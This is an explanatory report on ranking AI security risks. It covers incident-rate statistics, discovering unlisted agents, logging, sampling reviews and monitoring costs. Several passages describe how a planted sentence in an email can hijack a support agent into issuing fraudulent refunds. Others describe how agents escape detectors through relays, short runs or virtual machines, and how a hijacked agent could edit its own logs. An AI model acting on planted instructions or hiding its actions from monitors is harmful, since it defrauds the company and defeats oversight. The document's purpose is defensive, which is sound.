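Agents account for four times as many incidents as hiring tools, but far more agents are in use, and an individual hiring tool is four times as likely to have an incident. Incident counts therefore cannot show which kind of system is riskier unless they are divided by the number of systems in use. Dividing by tasks instead of systems can also change the answer. If each agent does a hundred times as much work as a hiring tool, agents look even safer per task than per system.

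Incident counts also miss some attacks. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. In an appendix, Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber risk specialist, explains why this does not mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering ransomware. An attack entered the data only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, the case met Verizon's criteria, and a contributor knew about it. A fraudulent refund that looks normal in B's log would go unnoticed, so it would not be counted.

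The missing denominator also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of organisations in IBM's study with an AI incident rose by about 61% in a year. Over roughly the same period, Hylender and colleagues found that the share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices tripled, from 15% to 45%. If use grew that fast in the organisations IBM studied, incidents per user may have fallen. The two studies cover different organisations, so the true rate can't be calculated from them.

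On 2 November, NIST published IR 8621, its account of the May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, in which more than 400 people took part. The areas NIST lists for future work include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, settling who is responsible for what among those who develop, deploy and use a model, and updating its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Better sharing would improve the count of failures, but calculating failure rates would also require organisations to report how many systems they run and what those systems can do.

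The US government's inventory of AI uses already provides much of the denominator needed to calculate incident rates. If agencies linked each security incident to an inventory entry, researchers could check whether high-impact uses accounted for more than their share of incidents and losses. This would test a ranking by use with little extra work, provided agencies recorded incidents equally well for high-impact and other uses.

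### What insurers could add

Insurers know how many of their customers never make a claim, so they can calculate claim rates across all the companies they insure, a denominator that breach studies lack. They can also ask about controls before any loss occurs, so customers aren't judging their defences after an incident. Insurers such as Coalition and Emergence Insurance contribute to Verizon's collection, but Verizon's breach statistics cover only organisations that suffered a breach, so they lack that denominator too. Neither Verizon's figures nor IBM's can be used to link a control to fewer claims per insured company.

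Martin-Vegue suggests that companies treat insurers' questionnaires as a clue to which controls matter, because the questions often reflect what insurers have learned from claims. The clue may be weak for AI, because a question about multifactor authentication for staff would not reveal whether B's key is three years old. Baker Donelson reports that only 46% of the organisations in IBM's study secure the credentials that machines and agents use in AI workflows. To learn which controls reduce AI losses, an insurer would have to ask how many agents each customer runs, what those agents can access and how the customer protects their keys, then compare claims among otherwise similar customers.

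### The evidence for each view

| Where to start | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Study that would decide the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most harmful uses | Healthcare breaches cost a third more than average in IBM's study | The most common AI incidents came from connections and cloud settings, which many uses share; company costs barely measure harm to outsiders | Link every federal AI incident to the inventory and compare losses, including harm to the public, for high-impact and other uses |
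| Shared vendors | Third parties played a part in 48% of the breaches that Hylender and colleagues studied | That share includes flaws in software the victims ran themselves; incident rates were similar for vendors' and open-source models | Record which systems fail together, and compare similar companies that use one vendor or several |
| Agents with wide access | Removing keys or adding firm limits sharply reduced failures with the same model | A chatbot without tools had the highest risk score in the test by Hofer and colleagues; tests do not show how often criminals attack | Give a random half of many similar agents narrower permissions, across several models, and compare their losses |
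| Basic controls everywhere | AI incidents were about eight times as common where organisations reported no access controls on AI | Organisations described their own controls, and those with good ones may be more careful generally | Introduce the controls in random order across many insured companies and compare claims per company, including those with no claims |

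## How monitoring data changes the order and extends coverage

Breach studies and attack tests from other organisations can't show whether B or C fails more often in the invented company, but the company's own monitoring records might. The company can start with almost any ranking if monitoring soon corrects the order, but a mistake could last for years if monitoring tends to confirm the first guess.

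### Five stages of coverage

A company can extend its monitoring in stages, and each stage yields data for re-ranking something.

| Stage | Data it yields | What the team can re-rank |
|---|---|---|
| Find unlisted AI systems | Systems that nobody had registered | The whole list, since a new system may belong near the top |
| Record owners and permissions | Who answers for each system, who supplies it, and what it can read and change | Systems by reach, and vendors by what depends on them |
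| Log prompts and tool calls | What each system does and how often | Systems by actual use, and permissions that nobody needs |
| Review a sample | The share of sessions that did harm, and why | Systems by estimated failure rate, and threats by frequency |
| Block automatically | Attacks stopped, and harmless work stopped by mistake | Controls, by the loss they prevent and the work they disrupt |

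The stages can overlap. The company might log everything D does while it is still looking for systems it has never heard of.

Finding more systems can make logging coverage look worse. Suppose a search finds F, a script that a finance analyst wrote to read invoices from her mailbox and schedule payments. Before the search, the company logged one of its five known systems, or 20%. Now it logs one of six, or 17%. A manager who reports only the percentage will seem to have lost coverage, even though the company now knows about more of its systems. F also belongs near the top of the queue, because it reads text from strangers, sees financial data and can start a payment.

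### Systems missing from the list

The most detailed public figures on how an inventory falls behind come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency (IRS) by GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress. In June 2025 the IRS listed 126 active AI uses. It had begun 43 uses before August 2022, when it first published an inventory, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. It added another 27 several months after work began, and 11 took one to two years or longer. The agency started work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats among users of IRS systems in November 2022, but did not list it until June 2025.

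Officials blamed some of the delays on changing rules about what counts as AI. But GAO also found AI that the IRS had left out, including identity checks by a contractor, ID.me, and several contracted tools that help criminal investigators gather information online. The officials in charge of the missing systems knew about the agency's AI rules but didn't know that they applied to contracted AI. Officials also hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. The IRS still had thousands of contracting documents to examine, so nobody knows how many more systems are missing.

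Other governments and agencies have similar gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems in 70 Dutch government organisations and found only 5% of them in the public register, though the organisations may have known about systems they had not published. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the US Small Business Administration published none of its required inventories from 2021 to 2024.

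Vendors' figures are more dramatic. CrowdStrike, which sells a service for finding unlisted AI, describes a customer that had 150 agents in its inventory but more than 500 in its systems. If that customer had logged all 150, it would have reported complete coverage when it had at most 30%. Another customer had approved no agent development but had more than 70 active agents. CrowdStrike chose these examples, and companies that pay for a search may already suspect a problem.

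In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% said their organisation had discovered unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 82% includes organisations that missed one agent and organisations that missed hundreds, so it doesn't measure what share of agents organisations fail to list.

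Agents are hard to find partly because they behave like ordinary software. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested several detectors on a Windows computer with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Two simple rules checked for a program that held an encrypted internet connection and also ran commands. Each flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, including an ordinary software installation, and missed two or three of the 12 agents.

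The researchers' own detector also checks whether a program is talking to a known AI service. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and detected each of the 12 agents in most of that agent's five runs, though the researchers had corrected it using some of the same cases. In separate tests, it missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine.

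An agent that connects only now and then may also escape a scan. Canale and Soulis scanned for one at 40 random moments and found it 15 times. At that rate, five independent scans would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.625^5) of finding it at least once. Regular scans are less dependable because they can repeatedly occur when the agent is disconnected. In one set of five runs where the scans and the agent both followed regular schedules, the detector missed the agent every time.

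Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many systems both have missed. Suppose a company finds 60 agents in network records and 50 by scanning laptops, with 30 agents on both lists. The scans found half of the agents in the network records. If the two methods are independent, the scans probably found about half of all agents, which puts the total at about 100. The company has found 80, so about 20 remain. The number missed is likely to be higher, because a short-lived script that escapes one search will often escape the other.

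### From a list to a record of actions

An inventory entry is useful for ranking only if it describes the system properly. GAO found problems, many of them blank fields, in 62 of the IRS's entries. A less obvious problem was that one entry covered several uses of the same system. The IRS had built the system to help select tax returns for research audits, but two other units now used it to choose taxpayers to audit for noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency could weigh the risks of each use, but IRS officials disagreed because all the uses had a similar goal. In the invented company, a single entry covering both B's earlier job of drafting replies and its refunds could make the refunds easy to miss.

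Logs show which of its permissions an agent actually uses. If three months of logs show that C never touched half of the repositories it can change, the company can remove that access with almost no disruption and reduce the damage C could do.

Reviewers can trace more of an attack when logs link related events. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logs of individual calls to models and tools, logs that link the steps of one task, and logs of messages between agents. In the refund fraud against B, a log of individual calls shows a payment that looks ordinary. A log that links the steps also shows the email that led to the payment, so a reviewer can find the planted sentence. If a hijacked scheduling agent had asked B for the refund, the team would need a log of messages between agents to trace the request.

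Many of the tools for this already exist. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes conventions for recording each agent run, model call and tool call as a timed step. The conventions come from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. The agents in that paper write separate logs, so following a request from one agent to another requires joining the logs.

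Logs are less useful if nobody can tell who acted. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. C would cause this problem if it ran commands under its developers' accounts, which is another reason to give each system its own credentials early.

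*AI Trust OS* (2026) argues that the records companies already collect to fix faults can serve as a fuller and more current inventory than any list kept by hand. These records could keep B's entry up to date but would miss F, because nobody connected the analyst's script to the monitoring.

### Updating an estimate by hand

Once the company has logs, staff can review a sample of sessions and count the harmful ones. A session is one run of an agent on one task. Suppose the team assumes before looking that 1% of sessions are harmful in both B and C, and gives that assumption the weight of 100 earlier sessions, one of them harmful. The updated estimate is:

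estimated rate = (1 + harmful sessions found) ÷ (100 + sessions reviewed)

| System | Sessions reviewed | Harmful | Raw rate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (coding) | 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% | 3 ÷ 1,100 = 0.27% |
| B (support) | 20 | 0 | 0% | 1 ÷ 120 = 0.83% |

C ranks first by raw counts because it is the only system with recorded harm. After the estimates are updated, B ranks first, because its 20 clean sessions are too few to lower its estimate much below the assumed 1%.

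Twenty clean sessions are only weak evidence that the rate of harm is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a rough upper limit on the true rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. With no harm in 20 sessions, the true rate could still be about 15%, while with none in 1,000 the limit would be about 0.3%. Small tests of detectors leave similar uncertainty. One detector that Canale and Soulis tested found none of the 12 agents, but their 95% interval for the share it can find still reaches 26%.

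The new order depends on the starting assumption. If the team had assumed a rate below about 0.24% for both systems, with the same weight, C would have stayed first. More reviews would make the assumption matter less. If the next 247 sessions from B were also clean, B's estimate would drop just below C's.

These failure rates don't account for the size of each loss. B's estimated rate is about three times C's, so if a harmful session in C costs more than about three times as much as one in B, C still has the higher expected loss per session. To compare annual losses, the company would then have to multiply each system's expected loss per session by the number of sessions it runs in a year.

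### Finding incidents where people look

The company reviewed 1,000 sessions from C and only 20 from B. If the team concentrates on C because it found harm there, it will find more, which will seem to justify the decision.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this problem mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In the model, an urn holds red and black balls, and each colour represents one of two areas. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes future patrols of that area more likely.

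When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls the urn started with, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the area with the 11% rate. An officer who chose an area at random each day would learn both rates.

The researchers also simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The estimated rates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to one area, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. In the invented company, customers' complaints about B would be the equivalent of those reports, but customers wouldn't complain about refunds they didn't deserve.

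When the rates differ, the officer at least ends up in the area with more crime, which is useful if the only aim is to find as many incidents as possible. But the company also needs to know the rates to decide which controls are worth buying, and its systems keep changing. If the team has stopped reviewing B by the time somebody gives B a new tool, the team will have no new data that could move B up the queue.

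### Correcting for where the team looks

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the reviewing time, perhaps a fifth, for sessions chosen at random from every system. The Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) calls random sampling a valuable tool for organisations whose algorithms profile people by risk, where a similar loop can arise. But random reviews find rare failures slowly. At C's estimated rate, reviewing 100 random sessions a month would turn up about one harmful session every four months, so the team should also follow up alerts.

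It then has to combine the two kinds of review. Ensign and colleagues do this by giving less weight to incidents from places that get more visits. If patrols go to an area 90% of the time, the method discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover there. In the simulations, this brought patrol rates close to the true incident rates. Survey statisticians get the same effect by giving more weight to observations they were less likely to include.

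Suppose an automatic monitor flags 50 of C's 10,000 sessions in a month. The team reviews all 50, along with a random 100 of the other 9,950. It finds ten harmful sessions among the flagged ones and one in the random sample. Each random session stands for 99.5 unflagged sessions, so the estimate is:

10 + (1 × 99.5) ≈ 110 harmful sessions, or 1.1%

The raw rate among reviewed sessions is 11 in 150, or 7.3%, and counting only the harmful alerts gives 0.1%. If the estimate is right, both figures are badly wrong. The estimate is also rough, because most of it comes from a single session.

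The policing model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their fix might fail without that assumption. Reviewers of AI logs will certainly miss some harmful sessions. The company can measure how many by planting known harmful sessions among those they check. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted sessions, the two harmful sessions they found in C probably mean there were about 3.3. The estimate for B is still zero, but its 20 clean sessions count as only about 12, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 25% on the true rate instead of 15%.

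Reviews cost money, so the team should also ask whether the result could change a decision. Suppose managers estimate a 60% chance that B loses $50,000 a year and a 40% chance that it loses $5,000, and that a $20,000 control would prevent the whole loss. If they buy the control without further review, they save an average of $12,000 after paying for it. If they knew the true loss, they would buy it only in the expensive case and save an average of $18,000. Further reviews are therefore worth at most $6,000. If the control cost $4,000, the reviews would be worth nothing for this decision, because the company should buy it either way.

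### Daily rankings of software flaws

Security teams already re-rank ordinary software flaws every day using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS draws on data such as the flaw's age, its vendor, online discussion and published attack code. EPSS leaves out a company's own controls and the damage an attack would do. Teams also watch a list of exploited flaws published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

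Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS against CVSS, the standard severity score, as a team with limited time would use them. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, used each method to select 5% of the flaws, and checked which ones CISA added to its list in the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later added to CISA's list | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Missed by both |
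|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40, so EPSS did much better than chance in 2025. The result for early 2026 rests on 11 flaws and could go either way, because many flaws share the same CVSS score. In the 2025 test, flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, and the tie-breaking rule decided which of them were included. Even the most favorable tie-break would have caught only nine of the 40.

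More than half of the flaws escaped both methods. The test also excluded flaws that CISA had listed by day 30. For 2025 there were 92 of those, more than twice as many as in the next 180 days. A team that re-ranked only once a month would be late for many of them.

Daily updates can show that exploitation is becoming more likely even as a flaw's severity score falls. A week after one flaw was published in December 2025, EPSS gave it a 3.5% chance of exploitation. By day 30, that had risen to 63.8%. Over the same period, the CVSS score that the researchers used fell from 9.9 to 8.8, which dropped the flaw from the CVSS selection. CISA listed it in March.

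The test used the fourth version of EPSS. Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS and sells support for it, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the fifth version, released on 15 June 2026, scored 0.633 at ranking exploited flaws above others. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. The true performance of any such method is hard to measure because a flaw missing from CISA's list may still have been exploited.

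### What AI lacks to copy this

EPSS depends on a large supply of shared evidence, which *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) puts at about 12,000 flaws exploited every month. Nobody collects comparable evidence for AI systems, and incident databases don't record how many systems are in use.

A more basic difficulty is that AI systems share few weaknesses that anyone could catalogue. A catalogued software flaw is the same in every copy of the product, so an attack on one company is a warning to all the others. B's weakness comes from a combination of model, instructions, tools and refund limits that no other company shares exactly. An attacker can also reword a planted sentence endlessly, which makes it harder to recognise than an attack on a known flaw.

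However, a common list could cover the parts that AI systems share. It could include compromised packages such as the malicious versions of LiteLLM, insecure connectors and model versions vulnerable to a particular attack. The company can already apply EPSS and CISA's list to the ordinary software beneath B and C, but these miss some known flaws. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known flaws that had no record in the shared catalogue, so tools that rely on it could not detect them.

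### When to rank again

Without daily scores, a company needs events that prompt it to look again:

| Trigger | Why the old position may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | The agent can do more damage | Its worst completed effect, before the change goes live |
| A new model version | Past sessions came from a different model | A fresh sample, giving old sessions less weight |
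| A new data source or group of users | More people can be harmed, or more strangers' text gets in | Permissions, and who can write to the source |
| An incident or near miss | The team probably underestimated the rate or the cost | Every system that shares the cause |

Old evidence is still useful after a model version changes. If the team counts each of C's earlier sessions as a tenth of a session, its 1,000 sessions become 100 and its two harmful ones become 0.2. The estimate rises from 0.27% to 1.2 ÷ 200, or 0.6%, until new reviews replace the old ones.

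An incident can move an estimate much further. If the next randomly reviewed session from B were harmful, B's estimate would rise from 0.83% to 2 ÷ 121, or 1.65%. If a customer's complaint revealed the session instead, the team shouldn't add it to the tally in this way, because it wasn't chosen at random. The team should still check B's limits straight away.

Near misses are worth recording because they reveal risks without an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a near miss as an event that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it says it may also apply to companies that use them.

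Vendors can change a product without the company asking. CrowdStrike warns that vendors add assistants and agents to approved products through routine updates, leaving the new features unapproved. Yearly reviews are a useful fallback, but they depend on having enough staff. The IRS requires its teams to update their entries at least once a year, but it suspended its own quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff.

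### Automatic blocking and the costs of logging

Only 11% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey automatically block actions that exceed an agent's scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry.

False alarms are one reason for caution. Suppose B handles 10,000 sessions a month, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful sessions and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. A reviewer could clear the alarms in a day or two, but automatic blocking would delay 198 honest customers. The company could first run the monitor without blocking anything, count the false alarms, and then turn on blocking only for the largest refunds. Firm limits on a single task, like those in RATION, need less of this testing because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

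SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' internal sessions over five months. Only about 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and it found others. That is a good sign, but the number of cases that both the monitor and the employees missed is unknown. OpenAI hopes to make the monitor fast enough to check actions before they happen.

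Storage is often cheaper than people's time. If D's 5,000 users each send 20 prompts a day, reviewing 1% of them at two minutes each would take about 33 hours of work every day. The company could review far fewer, since 1,000 random prompts a month are enough to detect most common problems.

Logging prompts also exposes whatever people type. An employee may ask D about an illness or a dispute with a manager, and B's logs contain customers' letters. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that some model providers let business customers switch off all logging of inputs and outputs. This limits what a breach at the vendor could reveal, but it also removes evidence the customer might need after an attack, unless the customer keeps its own logs. A company can reduce this conflict between privacy and evidence by recording tool calls for everyone, keeping the full text for a short time, and restricting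 who can read it. Canale and Soulis's detector reads no content, and it notifies users when it finds an agent on their computer.

Attackers have reasons to target the monitor itself. Its logs may contain passwords, as the support cases stolen from Cloudflare did, and a hijacked agent that can edit its own log can hide what it has done. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing monitors among their ten key practices. The company should store C's logs where C can't change them, and give the monitor its own entry in the inventory. A monitor that uses a language model to read B's email and can block refunds has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so it belongs near the top of the queue with B and C.
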